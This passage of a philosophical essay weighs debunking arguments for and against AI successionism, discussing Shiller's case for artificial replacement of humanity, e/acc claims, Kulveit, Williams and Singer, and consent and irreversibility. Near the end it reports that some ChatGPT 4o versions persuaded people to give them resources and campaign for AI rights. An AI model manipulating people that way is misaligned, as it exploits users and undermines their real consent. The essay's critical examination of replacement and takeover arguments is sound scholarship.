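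Critics will usually be unsure whether the group tracks the truth. If the two possibilities above are equally likely, the listener should expect 12 true assertions and an average of 32 false ones, so their confidence in the claim should be about 27%. In the 43% case, a second group that was equally reliable and reached the same view independently would raise the listener's confidence to 69%. If the second group had only repeated the first, the listener's confidence should stay at 43%.

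### Oxford, Harvard and a video about pets

Philosophers disagree about how often the schema applies. In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by definition and those that are true because of how the world is. Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and he was disturbed to think that he did so because he had studied at Oxford.

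He could have replied that he was lucky to have gone to the university that got it right. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended replies of this kind. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, answers with an imaginary experiment. A volunteer watches a short video and then reads data that seem to show overwhelmingly that pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The experimenters then explain that half of the volunteers saw a video with hidden cues, which led them to read the data in a particular way. The volunteer can't sensibly answer, "Pet therapy works, so I must have been in the other half." There is a 50% chance that the cues distorted the volunteer's judgment, and that judgment is the only reason for thinking that pet therapy works.

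The experimenters could have been victims of hidden cues too, but they have no evidence of it and needn't worry. Vavova concludes that people should become less confident in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. Cohen had thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers. At least one was evidently misleading its students, and it could have been his, so he should have become less sure. He could have stayed confident if he had known, for example, that Harvard's professors were so charismatic that their students believed whatever they said.

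White is more sceptical. As Vavova describes his view, Cohen's worry about his education is really about disagreement, because what troubled him was that equally clever people thought otherwise. Vavova points out that if a dictator brainwashed a whole country so that nobody disagreed, a citizen who found out would still have reason for doubt. White also warns that if people needed independent proof of their own reliability, they would have to give up nearly all their beliefs, because nobody can set aside everything they believe and still have something to check it against. Vavova's principle avoids this problem because it requires people to respond to evidence of error, not to prove that they are free of it. A critic therefore can't debunk successionists just by asking them to prove that nothing has biased them.

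Srinivasan doubts that debunking arguments can show that someone lacks knowledge, because the two sides will disagree about which process produced the belief. A critic might say that she is a feminist only because left-wing teachers made her one. She would answer that she reflected on women's experiences, with help from feminist theory. The critic can reply that only someone who already accepts feminism would think such reflection is a better method than believing one's teachers. Srinivasan sees no neutral way to settle this dispute.

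This is a serious difficulty when the disputed belief is the only evidence of how someone came to hold it, but there is often other evidence. If a man can give no reason for his view, adopted it a month after joining a new company, and dropped it a month after leaving, he probably did not reason his way to it. People can see this without deciding whether the view is true.

### A believer who relies on the physics

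An engineer might support succession because she accepts the argument in the e/acc notes. Her reason is bad, because Verdon and "bayeslord" draw conclusions about utility from claims about entropy, and conclusions about what is good from claims about what is likely. A critic who explains these mistakes has answered her. Pointing out that she read the notes at an impressionable age, or that Verdon runs a computer company, adds nothing, because neither fact would matter if the argument were sound.

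If she gave the view a 20% chance before she read the notes, the refutation should take her back to about 20%. Her feelings may not change to match, since, as Kahane remarks, bad arguments can go on influencing people who have consciously rejected them. Suppose the engineer agrees that thermodynamics favours nobody but still has a strong sense that the universe is on the machines' side. She no longer has an argument for this impression, and its history matters because it is left over from an argument she thinks is wrong.

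### A believer with successionist friends

A programmer moves to San Francisco and rents a room in a house where everyone thinks AI should replace humanity. Within a year he agrees. When a friend asks why, he says that everyone who has thought seriously about it can see it's true.

He is in much the same position as Cohen. If he had taken an equally good room across town, where people find the idea monstrous, he would probably find it monstrous too. On Vavova's view, he should set the belief aside and ask whether he has reason to distrust his housemates' judgment on such questions. Even if they are excellent at predicting how fast chips will improve, that is no evidence that they can tell whether a world without people would be good. If they would call such a world good whether or not it was, their agreement should leave his confidence at 20%. Ten housemates who talked one another into the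 view give him no more evidence than one would.

Learning from friends can be reasonable, since most of what anyone knows about vaccines or ancient Rome comes from other people. If the housemates had all started out opposed to succession, and each had changed their mind after years of separate study, their agreement would be some evidence for their view. The critic also needs evidence that living in the house explains this man's belief. General claims about the influence of accelerationist circles won't provide it, because there is little evidence for them.

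Srinivasan points out that anyone who resists a debunking argument has to believe they were lucky in their history. This is often reasonable. People today can think themselves luckier than the theologian William Paley, who died before Darwin was born and so didn't know that living things only look designed. They can add that Paley would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. But the programmer can't name any evidence that would persuade the people across town. Srinivasan thinks someone in this position can still know that they were the lucky one, and says this of her own feminist commitments, though she admits that it won't comfort a person who has already begun to doubt.

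### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller supports replacement on moral grounds of his own. His *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the ability to be happy and to love. It also assumes that human failings such as cruelty, prejudice and the decay of old age will be comparatively easy to leave out.

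Shiller then notes that most people agree it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own economic gain if this did far greater harm to future generations. The reason is not obvious, because such a large choice also affects which couples meet and which children are born. The people in the hotter world would not otherwise have existed, so if their lives are worth living, the choice has not made them worse off. Shiller argues that the duty must therefore be to avoid choosing lower overall well-being, and that people should then have just as much reason to choose higher well-being when they can. He concludes that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice, even if it changes who will exist, and calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.

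Shiller then argues that human lives are far from the best possible, and that artificial creatures could turn limited land, energy and raw materials into better lives. He concludes that once people can build such creatures, they should bring about their own extinction and leave the resources to their successors. Suppose the energy needed for a human life with a well-being of 5 could support an artificial life with a well-being of 8. Each human life would then leave total well-being 3 units lower than it could have been. This is Shiller's answer to anyone who asks why there can't be room for both.

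He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He also leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

Whatever Shiller's motives, readers who reject the argument still have to say where it goes wrong. They can reject the assumption that human failings will be easy to leave out, since it requires engineers to choose an artificial mind's character reliably. They can also deny that avoiding harm and providing benefits are so closely matched. It may be wrong to bring people into a ruined world where they can't have a decent life, even if there is no duty to create the happiest beings possible. Parents who can give a child a good life do nothing wrong by having that child instead of a different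 one who would have been happier.

Shiller replies to such objections that most large policies both help and harm later generations. If only the harm counted, people might have to reject policies that are good on the whole. That is a good reason to give the benefits some weight, but it doesn't show that they should count as much as the harm. His principle also applies only when people now would lose comparatively little, and many people would not call the end of humanity a small loss.

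These objections are about the argument and don't depend on the history of accelerationism. Explaining Shiller's view by his mood or his friends would leave out his reasoning. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues more generally that if people sometimes believe moral claims because they recognise good reasons for them, a purely scientific account of what causes those beliefs is as incomplete as it would be for competent mathematical beliefs.

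Debunking could undermine only the most basic premise of Shiller's argument, that well-being is worth having. Kahane lists the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad among the most obvious targets for an evolutionary debunking argument. But a critic who used that argument would also lose the usual reason for objecting to torture.

### "Inevitable" as a forecast

The claim that succession is inevitable is a prediction, so critics can examine its origins without first settling what moral truth is. They can check how often a group's earlier forecasts were right.

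Researchers who have seen unreleased AI systems may be more likely to predict a new ability when it really is coming. But people trying to raise money for an AI company have a reason to call its success unstoppable whether or not it is, so their claim should hardly change anyone's mind.

Even a well-informed group's claim that an outcome is inevitable isn't enough to convince a listener, because "inevitable" means close to certain. If the group is three times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, hearing it raises the listener's confidence from 20% to only 43%. Raising it to 99% would take a group about 400 times as likely to make the claim when it is true. It is hard to believe that anyone can predict so reliably who will govern the world in fifty years.

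*The Memetics of AI Successionism* recommends immediate scepticism towards anyone who claims to understand "the arc of history", because every genocidal ideology has included the same claim. A track record is legitimate evidence, but Kulveit counts only failures. A fair record would include the people who correctly predicted in 1900 that cars would replace horses. Forecasts about who will hold power are the most relevant comparison, and they seem to have been less accurate. Marx expected workers to overthrow capitalism in the most advanced industrial countries, but this hasn't happened.

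### Explanations that would debunk everything

The reader who warned that Kulveit's kind of explanation could undermine nearly every belief had a point. Every widely held belief has some feature that helped it spread. If that were enough to discredit a belief, people would have to give up both the germ theory of disease and the theory of memes.

Debunkers face a similar problem with their own standards. Under one popular standard, a person knows something only if the method they used to form the belief could not easily have produced a false one. Srinivasan observes that philosophers are much more likely to accept this standard if they trained at Oxford in recent years. If an accident of education is enough to undermine a belief, it also undermines belief in this standard.

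The schema's causal premise prevents this collapse, because a belief can spread easily and still track the truth. Kulveit's own example is the idea that a certain type of dark cloud means rain, which spreads because it helps people predict rain. Explaining why an idea is attractive debunks it only if the idea would have been just as attractive had it been false.

Kulveit's point that people can argue impressively for nearly any view about ultimate value supports the epistemic premise in the case of successionism. But it applies equally to people who reject succession. If arguments about value are worthless as evidence, then so are Kulveit's own arguments against successionist ideologies, which he calls "both false and dangerous".

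Kulveit's best reply is that people who can't trust such arguments shouldn't act on them when they can't undo the result. In an appendix to the essay, he writes that replacing humanity could destroy things whose value people don't yet understand, and that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, before deciding whether to hand over. He has a good reason to treat the two sides differently, because people who wait can still choose succession later, but they can't reverse it once they do. This is also an ordinary argument against acting on successionism now. A successionist can examine it, and it would be just as strong if discomfort had nothing to do with the idea's popularity.

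Richard Ngo would have preferred Kulveit to start with a neutral account of how ideas spread, then refute successionism, and only then explain its appeal. That is usually the better order, because readers who think a view may be true will not be satisfied with a theory of why people fall for it. It also guards against explaining away only the views one opposes. Another participant wondered whether being nearly certain of an AI catastrophe might also be comforting, since nobody could then blame themselves for failing to prevent it.

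### Origin, function and falsity

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three ways to criticise an ideology. A critic can object to where it came from, to what it does, or to its faults as a set of beliefs. *Theories of ideology* describes the third kind as criticism of defects in how people form, spread and accept the beliefs, rather than of their falsity. On that description, a debunking argument uses evidence about an ideology's origin to show that people have no good grounds for believing it.

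All three kinds of criticism appear in the debate about successionism. Critics who point out that England's physics doesn't favour intelligence are saying that a premise is false. Those who dismiss succession because Land later became a neo-reactionary are objecting to its origin, which is the genetic fallacy without some further argument. Kulveit's charge that successionist ideologies provide "moral cover for what would otherwise be recognized as evil" is about their function, as is the complaint that people with shares in AI companies benefit when the public thinks that slowing down would be pointless or wrong.

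Srinivasan finds this approach in Nietzsche and Foucault, who were less interested in whether people's moral ideas were true than in whose power those ideas supported. In a recent example, the historian Samuel Moyn argues that the language of human rights succeeded partly because it helped powerful countries justify intervening in weaker ones. A reader can accept his argument and still think that torture violates a human right.

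A belief can therefore serve someone's interests and still be true. A landlord who believes that rent controls cause housing shortages gains from that belief, and many economists agree with him. His own belief may be unjustified if his rents caused it, but a critic would need separate evidence that they did.

The charge that successionism provides moral cover requires evidence that it makes it easier for people to build dangerous AI. If successionism disappeared, most builders would still have the justifications that Kulveit considers more common. Successionism may matter more to the few who no longer believe the risk can be managed.

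The charge also holds only if there is something evil to cover. If Shiller were right, and the builders were making the kind of successors he describes, successionism would give them a good reason for what they do. Critics therefore have to show that succession is wrong before they can make the charge.

*Theories of ideology* attributes to functionalists the stronger claim that ideologies exist because they support unjust social orders. For successionism, this might mean that AI companies help the view spread by promoting people who are comfortable with replacing humanity. This is possible, but companies also have reasons to discourage the view, since few customers want to pay for their own replacement. Amodei has publicly rejected handing control to AI, and Altman's company employs Dean Ball, who lectures against it.

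A financial interest in a view can justify precautions even if the view is correct. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when it is sued, even though she might have decided the case fairly. For the same reason, the people who would profit most from handing power to AI should not decide for everyone else whether to do so.

### If there are no moral truths

A process can fail to track the truth about values only if there is such a truth. Kahane argues that debunking arguments about values therefore assume objectivism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitude to them. If values instead depend on what people care about, there is no independent fact for a person's deepest concerns to miss.

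The philosopher Sharon Street uses this to argue against objectivism. Natural selection had an enormous influence on what people value, because creatures that valued their own survival left more descendants than those that cherished death. Darwin thought that if humans had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. In Kahane's summary, Street gives objectivists two options. One is to say that selection led people towards independent moral truths, which is hard to believe because selection favours only what helps creatures leave descendants. The other is to say that selection had nothing to do with those truths, in which case most human values are probably mistaken. Street finds this implausible and concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. Richard Joyce starts from a similar argument but concludes that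 moral beliefs are unjustified, though people may have practical reasons to keep morality as a useful fiction.

This creates a problem for objectivists who want to debunk the programmer's belief. They can say that living with successionists doesn't track moral truth, but they also need an account of what does. Without one, the epistemic premise would apply to everyone's moral beliefs, including their own.

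People who agree with Street can still learn something from the origins of successionism, because much of the case for it rests on factual claims about whether machines can be conscious and whether anyone can stop superintelligence. The answers to these questions do not depend on what people care about, and a social circle can mislead its members about both.

A person's values can also fail by that person's own standards. Srinivasan describes views on which the truth about ethics can't differ from what people would believe after ideal reflection. On these views, debunking a value means showing that its holder would give it up after thinking properly, including about how they came to hold it. The programmer might move out and realise that he never wanted humanity to end and had only wanted his housemates to like him. But he might also look honestly at how he came to his view, correct every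 factual mistake and still want machines to inherit the world. On Street's view, the history of his belief would then give him no reason to change his mind. People who want humanity to survive could still oppose him, but not on the grounds that he had overlooked a fact.

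## The same argument turned on attachment to humanity

Accelerationists also explain away beliefs they reject. Land insists that people's values will die with them, attacking what Lê, in *The no-human future*, calls "human narcissism". In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and "bayeslord" call it "awfully anthropocentric" to think that improving human beings is the only moral way forward. They predict that people will one day look back on this view as they now look back on geocentrism. Larry Page called preferring humans to digital minds "speciesism".

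The comparison with astronomy is poor. Geocentrism was a claim about where things are, and in 1610 Galileo found evidence against the traditional version when he saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. A father who would save his own daughter first from a fire doesn't need to believe anything about her place in the universe, so no astronomical observation could show that he was wrong to save her. Human values will die with the people who hold them, but that doesn't count against those values. The machines' values would be no safer in the long run, since the stars that power the machines will burn out.

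### What natural selection would have produced anyway

The debunking schema gives accelerationists a better argument:

1. Causal premise: natural selection explains why people are loyal to humanity, because creatures that favoured their own kind left more descendants.
2. Epistemic premise: selection would have produced this loyalty whether or not humans mattered more than other beings.
3. Conclusion: the belief that humans matter more is unjustified.

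Some opponents of succession accept most of the causal premise. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. It argues instead from "a preference toward my own kind", which the writer calls "hardwired in me from biology" and compares to preferring relatives over strangers with similar traits.

Natural selection plausibly produced love of one's children and loyalty to a small group, but it is less likely to have produced attachment to humanity as a whole. Many of the dangers our ancestors faced came from other humans, so loyalty to the whole species would have brought them little advantage. Widespread concern for strangers on other continents is much more recent, and it came partly from argument, as when opponents of the slave trade persuaded people that Africans suffered just as they did. That argument was right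 about suffering, but it gives people a reason to care about anything that can suffer, including a machine if it can, so it doesn't support putting humans first.

Even if the debunking argument works, it is not evidence that machines matter more than people. Natural selection presumably also gave people their admiration for intelligence and for winners, and the fondness for offspring that makes "mind children" an appealing name for machines. A successionist who rejects every evolved attitude has to reject these too.

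"Humans matter more" can mean that they matter more in some absolute sense or that they matter more to people, and the argument also challenges only the first claim. Selection might well have made people believe that claim even if it were false. But the second claim is only about what people care about, so it stays true however they came to care.

### Ngo's objection

Accelerationists could turn the same argument on warnings about AI, as Richard Ngo pointed out in his comment on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He saw Kulveit's essay as a new weapon for one set of ideas against its rival, more sophisticated than calling worried people neurotic. He compared it to teaching readers about cognitive biases while always using Republicans as the example. Ngo admitted that he had made a similar mistake in a post about "wokeness", which he was now reluctant to send to people who didn't share his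 politics.

Concern about AI safety can easily be explained by its appeal. People who believe that AI may kill everyone can see themselves as part of a small group that has noticed the most important fact in the world, and some also earn their living from the belief. Another reader mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of the appeal is the feeling of having a secret insight. A participant wondered whether near-certainty of doom was comforting, since further bad news hardly hurts someone who already expects the worst. Kulveit's essay ends by advising readers to pause whenever an elegant way to resolve their unease about AI makes them look heroic, and this advice applies to safety researchers too.

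Kulveit partly agreed. He said he had overlapping concerns about the "doom memeplex" (a memeplex is a set of ideas that spread together and support one another) and had notes for an essay on it. He also accepted that he could have used several ideologies as examples. But he thought readers would be lost without a case study, and he had the impression that explaining how an ideology spreads weakens it "almost no matter what the ideology is". If he is right, such explanations warrant caution, because they weaken true beliefs as much as false ones and so can't help anyone tell which are which.

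The AI safety movement and attachment to humanity are different targets for this argument. Many of the movement's beliefs are about facts, such as whether people could control a system more intelligent than they are, and researchers can test some of them. Attachment to humanity is a value. Someone could think the movement's warnings are overblown and still hate the idea of humanity ending, or accept every warning and look forward to its end.

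### Williams and Singer

In his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that loyalty to humans doesn't depend on humans mattering to the universe. He observed that Renaissance writers who celebrated man as the most perfect creature, and Luther, who thought man hideously fallen, both assumed that humans mattered to the cosmos. People who despair at the size of the universe make much the same assumption, because they think human life has failed a test of cosmic significance, when there is no such test. If there is no cosmic point of view, humans can't be unimportant from it either, and Land's reminders of how small and temporary people are lose most of their force.

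Williams held that people who put humans first need mean only that "human beings are more important to us". A racist could say the same about white people. Williams replied that racists who had to justify themselves made false claims about other people's intelligence or morals, and that these claims helped sustain the racist system. People who hear that there are humans in a burning building try to rescue them without relying on any such claim. He admitted that this doesn't prove that the preference isn't a prejudice, since a critic could say it only shows how deep the prejudice is.

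Williams was more persuasive when he criticized the alternative, Peter Singer's view that whether it is wrong to kill a creature depends on its own characteristics, such as self-awareness and rationality, and not on its species. Williams asked why those characteristics should count when being human doesn't. If they count because people value them, he argued, then being human should count too, because people also value that. If they count because they are simply better, a critic of favoring humans is imagining that these characteristics are "being cheered on by the universe".

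That phrase fits e/acc much better than it fits Singer, because Verdon and bayeslord do think the universe favours intelligence. They accuse others of putting humans at the centre of the cosmos, but they put intelligence there themselves.

Singer thinks suffering and happiness are what matter. In *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (Nautilus, 2017), he writes that pain is equally bad whatever the species or home planet of the being that feels it. He asks his students whether scientists could rightly have killed and dissected E.T., the friendly alien in Steven Spielberg's film, and they unanimously say no. This is a good argument against ignoring a creature just because it isn't human, but Williams didn't defend doing that, and he thought of concern for animals as part of being humane. The students' objection to killing E.T. also doesn't imply that they would hand Earth over to him.

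Williams doubted that anyone could adopt a standpoint from which all suffering counts equally. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's well-being, often imagine an ideal observer who takes in all the suffering in the world. Williams thought that taking in so much suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer's reply that the observer would take in pleasures as well, and that only "an extreme pessimist" would expect the observer to want everything destroyed. Grau defends Williams by arguing that the pleasures would be little consolation to anyone who truly felt all that pain.

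Singer has the stronger argument here. An auditor can add up the debts of a thousand families without feeling each one's despair, and would probably make more mistakes if he did feel it. But Singer's principle doesn't favour succession by itself, because it counts human suffering and happiness in full. An argument for replacing humanity would also need something like Shiller's claim that people should make room for whoever could live better.

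Williams ended with a thought experiment that is close to control succession. Extremely benevolent and reasonable aliens arrive, who have been much more successful than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they will painlessly remove people's prejudices and some of their other peculiarities. Williams expected humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. He then supposed that the aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Collaborators who then objected couldn't be sure their objection wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

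The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, which Williams compared to a people's loyalty to its culture. He accepted that lies and violence often accompany such loyalties. Loyalty to humans can therefore be a good reason to resist a takeover without excusing everything people might do in its name, such as torturing a harmless alien.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, whose criticisms Grau discusses at length, objects that species membership is arbitrary. He imagines people discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. They probably wouldn't be much bothered, so he infers that species isn't what matters to them. Grau answers that the ordinary idea of a human being is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it, so the silicon people would still count as human in that sense. Since few people value their friends for their chromosomes, this also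 answers Faggella, who, as Vox reports, told the New York symposium that people could either tie their moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes" or ask cosmic questions.

A drawback of Grau's answer is that if neighbours made of silicon can be human in the sense that matters, an AI that had lived among people for long enough might become one of us too. People would then owe it some loyalty, but this would be no reason to let it replace everyone else.

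Savulescu also objects that if reasons depend on what people care about, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau points out that Williams allowed that reflection and imagination can change what people care about, so such parents may have a reason they haven't yet recognised. But someone might reflect carefully and still side with the machines, and Williams could call that person disloyal but couldn't show that they had made a mistake.

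### Valuable to whom?

Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, also rejects the cosmic point of view. Samuel has met more and more people who think humanity should accept being wiped out if a more valuable species can take its place, and asks, "more valuable to whom?" Samuel thinks value is "always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to themselves.

This is a good reply to anyone who ranks AI above humans from the universe's point of view. But the "someone" to whom things are valuable need not be human. If AI systems had experiences, their lives could be valuable to them, and a world containing only such systems would not be worthless.

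### Defending one's own territory

Some opponents of successionism recommend an attitude they call "territoriality". On this view, people may protect themselves and their place in the world, and may pursue goals simply because they have them, without first proving that nobody else could make better use of their atoms. Similarly, a homeowner can tell an intruder to leave without proving that she makes better use of the house than he would.

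But the founders of an AI company could defend their business in the same spirit and ignore any argument that it endangers everyone. An AI could claim all the space it can reach. *The Human Prejudice* quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." If territoriality means this, neither side has grounds to object to the other, and the stronger will win, as Land expects.

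A more modest version avoids the problem. The woman's right to her kitchen doesn't include a right to flood the flat below. A founder's right to run a company doesn't include a right to build something that could take control from eight billion people, and an AI's right to go on existing wouldn't entitle it to take over their cities. This rule applies equally to humans and machines, but it still allows humans to resist a takeover because they already live here.

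Even the modest version leaves open who should have the rest of the galaxy, where as far as anyone knows nobody lives. It also can't prevent a loss of control that happens without trespassing. Suppose farmers sell their fields to the owners of data centres, one at a time and for a good price, until AI companies own most of the land and everyone else must pay whatever rent they ask. No sale violated anybody's rights. To prevent this, people would need a common rule about what individuals may sell, justified by something other than each person's right to their own territory.

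### Whether the two sides come out even

Critics of successionism have proposed three differences that would still count in humanity's favour if people set aside how successionists and their opponents came to their views: extinction is permanent, most people haven't agreed to it, and whoever wants to change everything should have to prove their case. Without these differences, the two sides may seem to have only opposite preferences.

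The permanence of extinction matters even to someone with no loyalty to humans. Suppose she thinks replacing humanity is equally likely to make the world 1 unit better or 1 unit worse, so going ahead now has an expected value of 0. Suppose also that fifty years of study would give her the right answer 80% of the time, and that she would go ahead only if the answer was favourable. She would then have a 40% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 10% chance of losing 1, so waiting is worth 0.3 units, minus any value lost through the delay. If debunking arguments make her trust both sides' intuitions less, she has more to learn and a better reason to wait.

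This argument supports delay, but people who are loyal to humanity usually want more than delay. One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* thought Kulveit conceded too much by leaving room for a later handover. The reader guessed that most people, even if humans had become as intelligent as they could ever be, wouldn't want their descendants to dwindle away while AI prospered.

Waiting can also have permanent effects, for instance if a dictator used the time to secure lasting power with the help of obedient AI. Some forms of control succession are reversible at first. A city that lets an AI run its traffic lights can go back to the old system next week, though a country may be unable to take back command of its army from an AI.

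On the separate question of consent, Kulveit argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mainly have to rely on "force or trickery". He is very probably right, although nobody seems to have surveyed people about this.

The objection from consent survives even if people have poor reasons for refusing. A debunker might say they refuse only because evolution made them care about their descendants, but a patient may turn down an operation because of a bad dream, and the surgeon still has no right to operate. The objection does depend on the moral premise that people should have a say in what happens to them, and a debunker could ask where that premise came from. But successionists who complain about speciesism can hardly reject it, because they want others to respect minds whatever they are made of, and that includes human minds.

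Requiring consent rules out only some ways of replacing humanity. It doesn't rule out Shiller's proposal if every generation freely decides to have fewer children. The consent also has to be real. Kulveit points out that some versions of ChatGPT 4o, a model from 2024, already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though the model had not necessarily made much progress in moral philosophy. If people voted for a handover after years of talking to far more persuasive systems, the vote would be weak evidence of real consent.

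Kulveit also argues that extinction would betray the generations who struggled to get humanity this far, and that people alive today have no right to decide for all potential humans. These arguments are weaker. Many people in those earlier generations would have been appalled by religious freedom or votes for women, and later generations rightly adopted both anyway. And if the interests of beings who may never exist count, so do those of potential AI systems.

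The demand that whoever wants change must prove their case is much harder to defend. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go, not because the prosecution wants to change something. As a general rule, the demand would have favoured slave owners over abolitionists. It could also work against humans. Suppose AI systems had governed for two hundred years and some people wanted human government back. Those people would be the ones seeking change, but hardly anyone loyal to humanity would agree that they had to prove their case first.

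Evolution could easily explain a preference for the familiar too, so debunkers can attack this rule as readily as they attack loyalty to humans. Verdon and bayeslord also deny that staying the same is a safe default, and call trying to keep civilisation in its present state "a recipe for catastrophic failure". Demanding proof is reasonable for extinction, but only because extinction is permanent and most people haven't agreed to it. Even a very large change would need little proof if it were easy to undo and everyone it affected had freely accepted it.
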